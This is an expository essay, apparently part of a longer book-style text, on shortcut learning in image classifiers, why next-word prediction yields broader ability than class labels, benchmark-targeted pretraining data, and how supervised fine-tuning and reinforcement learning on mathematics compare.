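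Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* as a rule that works on test data from the same source as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always in the top right or bottom left of the picture and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved. Testing only on the original layout could not have revealed that the network relied on position, because position, shape and even the number of white pixels all gave the right answer. They also describe a pneumonia detector that did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and based its predictions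 largely on that hospital's pneumonia rate.

### Backgrounds and unusual views

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, measured how much real classifiers depend on backgrounds. They grouped part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle, and cut the objects out. Networks trained on the backgrounds alone classified 40 to 50 percent of pictures correctly, compared with 11 percent for random guessing. The researchers then pasted objects onto new backgrounds. Ordinary ImageNet networks scored 6 to 14 points lower when the background came from a random class than when it came from the object's own class.

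More accurate classifiers tended to get more images right from backgrounds alone, but lose less accuracy when given random backgrounds. The network with 67.9 percent ImageNet accuracy got 15.7 percent right from backgrounds alone and lost 13.6 points with random backgrounds. The one with 80.0 percent accuracy got 20.6 percent right and lost 7.8 points. This roughly fits the cow example, since a model can use grass as evidence and still give more weight to the outline. The trend is uneven, though, as a network in the middle of the accuracy range had the smallest loss, 6.0 points.

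Newer models have the same weakness. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) pasted objects onto backgrounds taken from increasingly unrelated classes and tested 35 models, including transformers and CLIP. Every model lost accuracy as the mismatch grew, by 9 to 19 points from the closest backgrounds to the most distant. With the object removed and the gap filled in, six representative models still named the missing object's exact class, out of 1,000, in 13.3 percent of pictures. They measured mismatch using classifiers' own weights, and distances based on WordNet or text gave different curves. The steady decline therefore reflects how classifiers arrange their classes, which may not match what a person would call an odd setting.

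ObjectNet varies the viewpoint as well as the background. Barbu and colleagues asked people to photograph household objects with their phones, from different angles and in different positions, and collected 50,000 pictures in 313 categories. *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) reports that these variations lowered the accuracy of the leading models of the time by 40 to 45 points compared with ImageNet.

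Shortcuts do not account for all of that fall. Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, pointed out that the models had received whole scenes, often with several objects in them. Giving them only the labelled object recovered around 10 to 15 percent of the loss. Many of the pictures are also hard for people, and those that people find easy tend to be easy for models too. The gap has since narrowed. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, report 87.2 percent on ImageNet and 72.8 percent on ObjectNet for a network trained on more than a billion unlabelled web images. The two tests have different classes, so the 14-point difference is only a rough measure of the gap.

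### The claim that networks prefer texture

The best-known shortcut that ImageNet classifiers learn is to rely on texture. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, used software to paint the texture of one object onto the shape of another, such as elephant skin onto a cat. They showed 1,280 of these pictures to people and to four convolutional networks, and counted only the answers that matched either the shape or the texture. These answers matched the shape 95.9 percent of the time for people, 42.9 percent for AlexNet and 22.1 percent for ResNet-50.

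Networks can do well on ImageNet by relying on texture rather than shape. A network restricted to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, far too small to contain the shape of most objects, still reached 70 percent top-5 accuracy. To stop texture from predicting the label, researchers repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures went by shape 81 percent of the time.

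The experiments with repainted pictures also showed that higher ImageNet accuracy does not always improve object detection, which requires finding objects as well as naming them. The network trained on repainted pictures scored only 60.2 percent on ordinary ImageNet pictures, against 76.1 percent for a standard ResNet-50, but detectors built on the two networks scored 70.6 and 70.7. A third network, trained on both kinds of picture and then further on the ordinary ones, scored 76.7 percent on ImageNet and 75.1 on detection.

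### What later tests left of it

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the painted pictures were unfair to the networks. The texture covered the background as well as the object, and it carried colours and bits of outline with it. People had answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much of its original accuracy each network kept:

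| Change to the picture | People | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texture smoothed away | 98% | 80% | 87% | 95% |
| Cut into 3 × 3 tiles and shuffled | 97% | 83% | 94% | 96% |
| Cut into 6 × 6 tiles and shuffled | 76% | 28% | 62% | 76% |

Shuffling the tiles leaves the texture inside each one intact, so a network that relied on texture alone should still have classified the pictures well. The basic ResNet-50 lost nearly three quarters of its accuracy on the small tiles, which Burgert and colleagues take as evidence that it relies mostly on local shape, meaning the form of an object's parts. They concede that the cuts add false edges, which could themselves cause errors. Most of the pictures were ones that a ResNet-50 had recognised with great confidence, so the percentages may not hold for harder ones.

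The same team found that the useful features depend on the subject of the images. Networks trained on satellite images relied most on texture, and those trained on medical images relied more on colour. This may partly explain why the ranking of networks on ImageNet carried over so poorly to practical datasets.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found a more basic fault in the painted pictures: neither people nor networks can reliably recognise what is in them. When networks could choose from all 1,000 classes, they named the shape in 4 percent of cases and the texture in 21 percent. Kim and colleagues made a new set with cleaner examples of each. They picked classes with an easily recognised shape, such as hourglasses, or texture, such as strawberries, and made the shapes and textures about equally recognisable. A standard ResNet-50's preference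 for texture was 0.49 on the new set, against 0.77 on the old one, where 0.5 means no preference. A value near 0.5 partly follows from the new set's design. More informatively, when they compared 32 versions of ResNet-50, those with higher ImageNet accuracy made more use of both shape and texture.

The original measure is also flawed because the share of answers that go by shape can rise when a network gets worse at textures, even if it gets no better at shapes. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces, arranged to form, for example, a wolf in one and an elephant in the other. A network scores only if it names both correctly, which would happen less than 2 percent of the time by guessing. Training on repainted pictures,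 which had greatly raised the original measure, made little or no difference to this score.

ImageNet accuracy did not predict the anagram score either. A vision transformer trained on labels had 76.4 percent accuracy on ImageNet and solved 23.6 percent of the pairs. Another of the same size, trained to match pictures to captions, had 75.0 percent accuracy and solved 77.8 percent. The two models also differed in training data, so the result does not establish that labels caused the gap, but it does show that models with nearly equal ImageNet accuracy can differ threefold in another ability.

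Labels are probably not the whole cause, because the same labels can produce a very different network. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, began training with blurred, low-contrast, faintly coloured pictures and gradually sharpened them to imitate a child's developing eyesight. On a dataset of 1.5 million pictures, a ResNet-50's share of shape answers rose from 34 to 70 percent, and its accuracy rose from 63.0 to 65.0 percent. Stronger settings raised the shape share to 90 percent. The shape figures come from the disputed painted pictures, but the method also helped on a separate test with abstract shapes hidden in scenes, where the network trained with the strongest settings found 36 percent of the shapes, compared with 9 percent for a standard network.

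Convolutional networks with basic ImageNet training rely less than people do on how an object's parts fit together, and better training narrows the difference. The stronger claim that convolutional networks mostly ignore shape no longer looks right.

### Judging which pictures look alike

Besides relying on shortcuts, a network trained to name objects can lose abilities that naming does not require. One test of this is to compare its judgements of similarity with people's. For the BAPPS dataset, people saw a small patch of a photograph and two distorted copies, perhaps one blurred and one noisy, and chose the copy that looked closer to the original. Researchers compare a network's internal features for the three patches and treat the copy whose features are closer to the original's as the network's choice. If four out of five people preferred one copy, the network scores 80 out of 100 for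 choosing it and 20 for choosing the other. People score only 73.9 on average because they often disagree with each other. A network with random weights scores 64.3.

Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues (2022), in *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?*, trained 722 networks on ImageNet pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, the size of the BAPPS patches. The similarity score first rose with ImageNet accuracy and then fell:

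| Network | ImageNet accuracy at 64 × 64 | Similarity score |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | none | 64.3 |
| ResNet-6 | between 20% and 40% | 69.1 |
| ResNet-18 | 52.0% | 68.5 |
| EfficientNet-B5 | 66.3% | 67.2 |

ResNet-6, which has only six layers, closes half the gap between the score of a network with random weights and the human score, while EfficientNet-B5 closes 30 percent of it. Kumar and colleagues found the same rise and fall when they varied a network's depth, its width or how long it trained. Some of the best scores came from networks they stopped training within a few passes through the data.

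Past a certain point, image classifiers' similarity scores fall as they get better at naming objects. Kumar and colleagues found no correlation between a network's sensitivity to distortions and its similarity score, so the fall does not seem to come from classifiers learning to disregard blur and noise, which don't change the correct label. A greater reliance on fine detail did not explain the fall either, and they leave the cause open. Even the best classifiers scored well above networks with random weights, so learning to name objects does teach a network something about similarity.

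### Where things are in a picture

Position is another thing that a class label does not need. To test how well a network's features preserve it, *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?* connects 15 ImageNet-trained networks, one at a time, to the same language model. The network's weights stay fixed, and a small connector turns its features into a form that the language model can use. The combined system then answers questions about pictures and marks the place of an object that a phrase describes, which is called localisation. These are the smallest and largest versions of three designs:

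| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Question answering | Localisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxViT-T | 83.4% | 58.8 | 15.8 |
| MaxViT-L | 84.9% | 57.3 | 10.8 |
| MambaVision-T | 82.3% | 54.4 | 21.0 |
| MambaVision-L2 | 85.3% | 56.9 | 31.2 |
| VMamba-T | 82.6% | 62.1 | 39.2 |
| VMamba-B | 83.9% | 61.4 | 27.9 |

The larger MaxViT classifies better than the smaller one but does worse on both of the other tasks, while the larger MambaVision does better on all three. Across all 15 networks, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and localisation is only about 0.1. The network's design matters much more. VMamba passes information along the rows and columns of the picture in every layer, which may help it preserve positions even though predicting the labels doesn't require them.

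The study's explanation for the decline in MaxViT is that large networks overfit to the goal of classification, so their features keep what identifies the main object and drop most of the spatial detail. Some networks in the study did well on other classification datasets but badly with the language model, which is consistent with this explanation. Further training on detection or segmentation (assigning a class to every pixel) also improved localisation in many cases.

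However, a network can score low on localisation even when its features retain the spatial detail. One large network trained on detection scored only 13.1 with a two-layer connector and 44.6 with a three-layer one. Its features already contained the positions, but the two-layer connector had not passed them on. The study reports this improvement for networks trained on detection, not for MaxViT, so the loss of spatial detail remains a plausible explanation for MaxViT's result, though nobody has tested it directly.

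### DINOv3 and the cost of a good summary

Siméoni and colleagues observed spatial detail deteriorating during the training of DINOv3, a vision transformer from Meta with 6.7 billion weights. The model cuts a picture into patches and computes a list of features for each patch, plus one list that summarises the whole picture. Classification uses the summary, called a global feature. Segmentation and other tasks that need an answer for every part of the picture use the patch features, called dense features.

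As training went on, classification from the summary kept improving, but segmentation peaked after about 200,000 steps and then declined, eventually falling below its early level. The patch features had grown more similar to the summary. Early on, a patch from one object mainly resembled its neighbours on the same object, but later it also resembled unrelated patches across the picture.

The remedy, called Gram anchoring, uses an earlier copy of the network whose patch features are still good. If the rows of $X_S$ are the current patch features, scaled to length 1, and those of $X_G$ are the earlier copy's, the added loss is

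$$L_{\text{Gram}} = \lVert X_S X_S^\top - X_G X_G^\top \rVert_F^2 .$$

Each product is a table of how similar every patch is to every other, and the loss adds up the squared differences between the two tables. Suppose a picture has two patches and the earlier copy gives them the unrelated features (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the current network gives them (0, 1) and (1, 0), the loss is zero, because the patches are still unrelated. If it gives both (1, 0), the loss is 2. The features can therefore change as long as the similarities between patches stay the same. Siméoni and colleagues added this loss after a million steps. Segmentation improved markedly within another 10,000, and most whole-picture tasks changed little.

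DINOv3 learned without labels, so the conflict also occurs outside supervised learning. It can arise whenever training puts more weight on a summary of the picture than on its parts. The repair also shows that one network can represent both the whole picture and its parts well, if its training rewards both.

A classifier can also lose information when it summarises an image. Bersch and colleagues found that a label-trained vision transformer misclassified some pictures even though many of their patches indicated the right object. A simple rule that used the patches raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points, but they measured this gain on the same pictures they had used to develop the rule.

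### What other tasks reuse

Even so, ImageNet networks were the standard starting point for detection, segmentation and much of medical imaging for about a decade. Kumar and colleagues themselves list tasks on which more accurate ImageNet classifiers generally do better, including detecting objects, estimating body poses and predicting recordings from monkeys' brains.

When engineers reuse an image classifier for a new task, they normally discard its last layer, which serves only the original 1,000 classes. They keep the earlier layers, whose features respond to edges, textures and parts of objects, and add new layers for the new task, with or without fine-tuning the old ones. A detector for cracks in steel doesn't need the class "husky", but it needs features that respond to edges, and a few thousand pictures of steel may be too few to learn good features from scratch.

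Features learned from labels can still outperform newer alternatives on some images. *Rethinking Transfer Learning for Industrial Inspection* (Gharbage, Teulière et al., 2026) compared networks of the same design that had learned either from ImageNet's labels or by imitating DINOv3. On colour pictures, such as steel surfaces, the DINOv3 version had no clear advantage with frozen weights but did better after full fine-tuning. On X-rays of metal castings, the ImageNet version did better in both settings. Only one of the four datasets used X-rays, so the X-ray result may not apply to X-rays in general.

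Reuse tends to fail when the first task did not require what the second one needs, even when the pictures are similar. In *Understanding the Transfer Limits of Vision Foundation Models*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied two networks pretrained on prostate scans and adapted them to five other tasks on prostate scans. One had learned by filling in hidden parts of the scans. Pretraining helped it a lot with correcting distorted scans, a similar task, but barely helped with grading cancer risk, where it scored 0.634 with pretraining and 0.620 without. Across the five tasks, the gain over specialised models was larger where fine-tuning had changed the features less. Engineers can't use that measure to predict whether reuse will work, because it is available only after fine-tuning. Pretraining also matters less when the new task has plenty of data or when its features are easy to learn,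 as with the aircraft pictures on which Kornblith and colleagues found almost no benefit.

All the successful cases involve perception. The new task depends on recognising what is in a picture or where it is, and detecting edges and parts helps with that. Multi-step reasoning requires more. To work out how many dogs would be left in a photograph if the two nearest the gate ran off, a network must find the dogs and the gate, compare distances, and subtract two from the number of dogs. ImageNet training may supply features that help with finding the dogs, but a network can learn to output the label "husky" without learning the remaining steps, and the test marks "husky" correct whether or not the network could carry them out. In the experiments that connected image networks to a language model, the image network supplied only the features. The language model, which had acquired its abilities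 mainly from text, had to combine them with the question and produce the answer.

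## Why learning from text gave broader ability than learning from labels

The language models in those experiments were trained with the same loss function as the image classifiers. A language model gives a probability to every possible next word in a text, and training lowers the cross-entropy between those probabilities and the word that actually follows. Architecture doesn't explain the difference in breadth either, since a vision transformer trained on ImageNet's labels is still only an image classifier. The remaining explanation is the data and what a model has to work out to predict them.

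### The next word as a label

Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so each prediction is a classification with 50,257 classes instead of ImageNet's 1,000. For a text with tokens $s_1, \dots, s_n$, the loss is

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln p(s_t \mid s_1, \dots, s_{t-1}).$$

Each term is the same loss as in the cat photograph example, except that the input is the preceding text instead of the picture and the label is the next token instead of "cat". Nobody has to write the labels, because the text already contains them. A page of 500 tokens supplies about 500 labelled examples. Researchers usually call this self-supervised learning.

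Text also provides far more information to learn from than class labels do. Picking one of 1,000 classes takes at most 10 bits, so ImageNet's 1.28 million training labels hold at most about 13 million bits. GPT-2 trained on 40 gigabytes of text, which holds about 40 billion bits, or 3,000 times as much, at one bit per byte, roughly the rate GPT-2 reached on Wikipedia text. But quantity cannot be the whole explanation, because a large file of random digits would hold even more bits and a model would learn nothing from it.

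### What a good prediction takes

An image classifier that gives equal probability to 1,000 classes has a loss of ln 1,000, or 6.9, on a photograph of a husky. Recognising the husky brings the loss close to zero. A language model might have to predict the number 408 in a worked solution that ends "so 17 boxes of 24 pens hold 408 pens". If it has learned only that a three-digit number belongs there, it spreads its probability over 900 numbers and has a loss of 6.8 (counting each number as one token). To reduce its loss by almost as much as the classifier did, it has to multiply 17 by 24 or have memorised the product.

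Being able to translate can also help a model predict text. One page in GPT-2's training text quotes the French sentence "Je ne suis pas un imbecile", followed by the English in brackets, "I'm not a fool". Many words could follow "I'm not a", but a model that can translate the French will favour "fool".

Suppose a detective story with six suspects ends with the words "the murderer was". A model that gives each suspect equal probability has a loss of 1.8 on the name. It could do better by keeping track of who was where and who lied, or by picking the character who seemed least suspicious, which is a shortcut like recognising a cow by the grass behind it. Training does little to push a model beyond the shortcut. Getting that one name right in a novel of 100,000 tokens lowers the average loss by less than 0.00002, so the model learns spelling, grammar and common facts first. GPT-2 also could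 not have used most of the clues, because it processed at most 1,024 tokens at a time.

Researchers have tested this kind of prediction on a smaller scale with LAMBADA, a set of passages whose last word people can guess only after reading at least 50 tokens of context. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) report that GPT-2 raised language models' accuracy on LAMBADA from 19 to 53 percent. Most of its mistakes were words that could continue the sentence but not end it, and filtering these out raised the score to 63 percent.

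Radford and colleagues also give a more formal reason to expect broad ability from next-word prediction. A translation exercise can be written as one sequence containing an instruction, an English sentence and its French translation. Supervised training scores only the French part, while language modelling scores every token with the same loss. A model that predicts the whole sequence as well as possible therefore also predicts the French part as well as possible, and the same holds for any other task that people demonstrate in writing. However, this argument assumes the best possible prediction, and real training stops well short of that. In preliminary experiments, sufficiently large models learned several tasks this way, but much more slowly than with explicit supervision.

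### From fine-tuned specialists to prompts

In the late 2010s, most progress on language tasks came from training on labelled examples, often after pretraining on text. Stanford researchers released SQuAD in 2016. It has more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and a model answers each one by selecting a span of words from the paragraph. In January 2018, systems from Microsoft and Alibaba narrowly passed the human score of 82.3 percent. GLUE, released in 2018, combines nine tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Models passed its estimated human average of 87.1 in mid-2019.

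Small changes to the questions showed how narrow such systems were. In 2017, Robin Jia and Percy Liang added one distracting sentence to each SQuAD paragraph. The average score of 16 models fell from 75 to 36 out of 100, although the right answers had not changed. In 2019, Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen tested BERT, a Google model, after fine-tuning it on one of GLUE's tasks. It tended to accept that "the doctor paid the actor" follows from "the doctor was paid by the actor", apparently because the sentences share most of their words. Radford and colleagues called the systems of the time "narrow experts" and blamed training on one task at a time.

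"Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners" tested GPT-2 on the tasks below without updating its weights for any of them. Only the prompt, the text that the model has to continue, indicated what to do. For a summary, the prompt was the article followed by "TL;DR:". For a translation, it started with a few example sentences paired with their translations.

| Task | GPT-2 in 2019 | For comparison |
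|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | 55 | 89 for people |
| French to English | 11.5 | 33.5 for the best system trained without paired translations |
| Summarising news | 21.4 | 21.0 for three random sentences, 32.8 for the best system |
| Factual questions | 4.1% | 30% to 50% for systems that search documents |

The first three rows measure overlap with reference answers on different scales. Most of these results were poor by the standards of the time, and GPT-2 often answered "who" questions with a name from the passage. But a single model produced all of the results. It had even learned some French from about 10 megabytes of French text that was accidentally left in the training data when the team removed non-English pages.

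In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3, with over 100 times as many weights as GPT-2, gave much stronger evidence that learning from text produces broad ability. With a few solved examples in the prompt, it added two-digit numbers correctly every time, three-digit numbers 80 percent of the time and five-digit numbers 9 percent of the time. On SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, it scored 71.8 from 32 examples per task, slightly above a fine-tuned BERT at 69.0 and far below people at 89.8. Later models do far better.

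A benchmark score is better evidence of general ability when a model works from a prompt than when it has been fine-tuned for the test. A fine-tuned model trains on thousands of examples written in the same way as the test, so it can learn rules that work only there. A prompted model sees only a few examples, so it learns much less about the test's quirks and has to rely mostly on what it learned from general text, which is more likely to help with other questions of similar difficulty. The score can still mislead, because people judge a question's difficulty by how they would answer it themselves, and the model may answer it differently.

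### The Winograd challenge and "AI-complete" tasks

Researchers used to call a task AI-complete, by analogy with NP-complete problems, if they thought a machine would need general intelligence to do it. Solving one such task would then amount to solving AI. Understanding ordinary language was a standard example. In 2010, the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test meant to isolate the common sense that understanding language requires.

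Each item in the challenge comes from a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", "it" means the trophy. If "small" replaces "large", "it" means the suitcase. The test uses one sentence of each pair at random, so a rule such as "choose the nearest noun" is right half the time, the same as guessing.

At a contest in 2016, no system did much better than chance. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) dates the first better-than-chance result, 57.1 percent, to 2018. GPT-2 reached 70.7 percent in early 2019 without training on the task. Its training text gave away the answer to only one of the test's 273 sentences. By November 2019, a fine-tuned model had reached 90.1 percent.

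In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), some of whom built the test, conclude that it was easy for people and easy to score, but not an adequate test of common sense. They had assumed that a machine would need the same knowledge as a person to work out what a pronoun refers to, but a fine-tuned model may be able to use what it has learned about sizes and containers only to interpret pronouns. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in 2011 that the challenge would attract clever tricks for one narrow type of sentence.

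The task probably required less general intelligence than people thought. It could still count as AI-complete if the winning model was generally intelligent, but that is hard to believe of a fine-tuned system that did little except choose between two nouns.

The same mistake is possible with the arithmetic solution and the detective story, since a model may predict the last word without reasoning as a person would. The argument for broad ability is stronger for text as a whole than for any one example, because a trick that lowers the loss on pronouns does not help with arithmetic, French or identifying a murderer. Kocijan and colleagues similarly suggest that a real test of common sense may need larger tasks, such as carrying out a new job from spoken instructions. They doubted whether language models had consistent common sense, but they were writing about the models of 2022.

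### CLIP and the limits of an ImageNet score

OpenAI applied the same idea to pictures in 2021 with CLIP. During training, CLIP compares each picture with every caption in a large batch, using a cross-entropy loss in which the picture's own caption is the correct class. To classify a new picture, a user writes a short description of each class, such as "a photo of a husky", and CLIP picks the description that fits best. Users can therefore choose any classes they can describe.

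CLIP matched the original ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet without using any of the dataset's 1.28 million labelled training examples. In its announcement of the model, OpenAI also compared CLIP with a larger ResNet that has the same ImageNet accuracy, 76.2 percent. But CLIP scored 35 points higher than this ResNet on sketches of ImageNet's classes (60.2 percent against 25.2) and about 40 points higher on ObjectNet's pictures of household objects in odd positions (72.3 against 32.6).

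*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) reports that CLIP had an advantage over standard models on naturally varied collections like these two, but generally did no better than they did on other kinds of change.

Replacing labels with captions is not enough to give a model broader ability. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) includes CLIP models trained only on ImageNet pictures with captions. Like networks trained on labels, they did no better on other collections than expected from their ImageNet accuracy, and they typically lost more than half their accuracy there. CLIP models trained on large web collections did far better, and kept part of their advantage after fine-tuning on ImageNet. The web collections are much larger as well as more varied, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of size and variety.

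### General models as ImageNet classifiers

If broad training gives broad ability, we might expect general models to do well on ImageNet too. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested five language models that accept pictures. They used 31,250 validation images from 625 classes and relabelled every image, accepting several labels where several objects appear. They mostly left out wild animals that only experts can tell apart.

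| Model | Type | Original labels | New labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | Classifier trained on ImageNet labels | 90.1% | 90.0% |
| SigLIP 2 | Matches pictures with text, like CLIP | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| GPT-4o | General | 76.4% | 82.4% |
| Qwen3-VL | General | 68.7% | 76.7% |
| PaliGemma 2 | General | 37.1% | 47.9% |

The new labels cut EVA-02's lead over GPT-4o from 13.7 points to 7.7. Part of that change comes from the new scoring, which counts every answer as correct on the 4 percent of images that show none of the 1,000 classes. This most helps models that had not reproduced the original labels. But EVA-02 had learned ImageNet's conventions along with its classes. On the 1,894 images where the new labels replace the original with a single different class, it was right only 27 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for GPT-4o.

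The form of the question affected scores even more than the labels did. Kisel and colleagues gave GPT-4o 625 of the pictures in several ways and scored its answers against the original labels. It scored 99.6 percent with four choices and random wrong answers, 90.7 percent when the wrong answers were classes that EVA-02 tends to confuse with the right one, and 74.7 percent when it had to choose among all 1,000 classes. The strict format understated how much LLaVA-OneVision, another general model, could recognise. More than a quarter of its answers were not on the list. Letting it answer freely and then matching each answer to the class name closest in meaning raised its accuracy on the full set from 43 to 62 percent.

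GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the team could not test GPT-5 reliably, so these scores don't show how well the best models of late 2026 perform. They do show that a model with broader ability can score lower on a benchmark. GPT-4o can write a program or explain a joke as well as classify images, yet EVA-02 outscored it on ImageNet, even with better labels.

### Choosing text to suit a benchmark

Next-word prediction can also produce specialists, if the text is narrow enough. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) tests this by selecting web documents that resemble the questions in chosen benchmarks. The method converts the benchmark questions and a sample of 10 million documents into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning. It then ranks the documents by similarity to each question and keeps each document's best rank. A small classifier learns to recognise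 the top tenth and then filters the whole collection. The questions come from the benchmarks' training sets, and using the test questions instead gave almost the same results.

Each row below describes a language model with 7 billion weights. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most likely continuation of an everyday scene. MMLU contains exam questions from many subjects, and WinoGrande is a set of Winograd-style sentences much larger than the original Winograd set.

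| Text selected to resemble | HellaSwag | MMLU | TriviaQA | WinoGrande | Average of ten benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 61.5 | 28.7 | 15.6 | 69.0 | 54.1 |
| MMLU | 50.8 | 53.0 | 25.3 | 69.7 | 56.9 |
| TriviaQA | 50.4 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 65.7 | 58.7 |
| WinoGrande | 59.8 | 27.7 | 21.7 | 72.2 | 54.6 |
| All ten | 59.9 | 48.9 | 40.4 | 71.0 | 62.3 |

All the models learned by predicting the next word, yet the one built for HellaSwag scored barely above the 25 percent expected from guessing on MMLU. Training on text similar to all ten benchmarks gave the best average score and lowered scores on most of them by only a few points, though by more on TriviaQA.

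With ten times as much training, the researchers compared this mixture with two others, and also tested the models on 39 further benchmarks:

| Text selected to resemble | The ten benchmarks | The 39 others |
|---|---|---|
| The ten benchmarks | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| The 39 others | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| Neither (a standard quality filter) | 64.8 | 46.3 |

The model built for the ten standard benchmarks scored highest on them but lowest on the other 39, so ranking by the usual scores would have put the narrowest of the three models first. The model built for the 39 roughly matched the standard-filter model on the ten. The variety of targets seems to be the reason, since going from one target to five did not improve results on benchmarks outside the target set, but adding more after that did.

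Ordinary developers face a milder form of the same problem, because they do not know how much of a competitor's training text resembled the test. In the essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt compares this to two students, one of whom has prepared more for the exam. Hardt proposes fine-tuning every model on the same task data before comparing them.

### Whether a lower loss means greater intelligence

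*Minimizing Loss ≠ Maximizing Intelligence*, an online essay, objects that predicting text well is the wrong goal. Its main example is a model that learns chess by predicting the moves in every recorded game. The model has to learn how weak players blunder and which openings were popular in the 1960s, as well as how to win. The records take up several gigabytes, while Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, stores its method for judging moves in 3 or 4 megabytes. On this view, a language model uses nearly all its capacity on patterns that nobody needs, and its loss can keep falling without much gain in useful ability.

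This is partly right, as a small calculation shows. Suppose strong players made 10 percent of the moves in the records and weak players made the rest. In one position, strong players choose the winning move 90 percent of the time and a tempting mistake 10 percent of the time, while weak players choose the winning move 30 percent of the time and the mistake 60 percent of the time. A predictor minimizes its loss by giving the winning move a probability of 0.36 and the mistake 0.55, so its first choice is the mistake. Averaging over many people corrected the mislabelled huskies because those errors were random, but here most of the players make the same error.

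If the record begins with the players' ratings, however, the same predictor gives the winning move a probability of 0.9 for strong players. It had learned the move but needed the right context to produce it. The essay accepts this and recommends asking a language model to play as Magnus Carlsen, but still objects that the method is wasteful. A commenter replied that AI systems train on so much more data than any person sees that even a very wasteful method could learn more than a person does. The commenter added that a model can train on solutions that have passed a check, which rewards success instead of imitation. The essay's author agreed that enough data and computing power could make up for the inefficiency, but suspected, without claiming a proof, that getting enough would be very difficult.

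Some text records more than its writers could do unaided. A table of boiling points comes from measurement, and the number after "17 times 24 is" depends on arithmetic, not on the writer's talent. Training a model to predict such text rewards correct answers, much as training on laboratory measurements let AlphaFold go beyond human judgement.

The data-selection experiment supports the essay on two points. The researchers did not use training loss to compare collections of text, because easier text gives a lower loss whether or not models learn more from it. Models trained on text chosen for the ten benchmarks also reached the same scores as models trained on unfiltered text, with about a fifth of the computation, so much of the web was of little use for those tasks. But the best share of the text to keep rose from 3 percent for small models to 30 percent for models trained with 1,000 times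 as much computation. If most patterns in text were only a burden, larger models should not have gained from a wider selection.

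## What training on one task does to a general model's other skills

Researchers can test skill transfer directly by taking a language model that has already learned from a broad range of text, training it further on one subject, and comparing it with a copy that did not get the extra training. They usually choose mathematics because a program can check the final answers. Models trained this way often improve at science and programming too, but how much they improve depends on the training method, who wrote the solutions, and sometimes how the tests score an answer.

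### Worked solutions and checked answers

Supervised fine-tuning needs problems with complete written solutions, which now mostly come from a stronger model, called the teacher. Researchers collect several of the teacher's solutions to each problem and keep one whose final answer is right. The model then learns to predict that solution token by token, with the same cross-entropy loss as in pretraining. In *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) write each solution as a chain of reasoning followed by an answer, and the standard loss covers both. A long chain can run to thousands of tokens, so nearly all the tokens the model learns to predict are reasoning.

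Reinforcement learning (RL) needs only the problems and their final answers. The studies below use a version called GRPO, which works as follows:

1. The model writes several attempts at the same problem, for example 16.
2. A program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation.
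4. Training makes the tokens in attempts with a positive result more likely, and those in the other attempts less likely.

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt gets 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every attempt gets zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. RL therefore depends on problems the model already solves some of the time.

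Supervised training also uses a teacher's writing, while in RL the model learns from its own. If a teacher's solution continues with "Alternatively" where the model gives that word a probability of 0.001, the loss on the word is 6.9, and training pushes the model towards it with a strength of 0.999 out of a maximum of 1. For a word with a probability of 0.6, the loss is 0.5 and the push is 0.4. In RL, the model would write "Alternatively" at that point about once in a thousand times, and most of the text it learns from was already likely.

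### The same problems, two kinds of training

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared the two methods on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-weight model from Alibaba that had been pretrained but not tuned for conversation. One copy learned from long solutions written by the larger Qwen3-32B, while the other got only a reward for correct answers.

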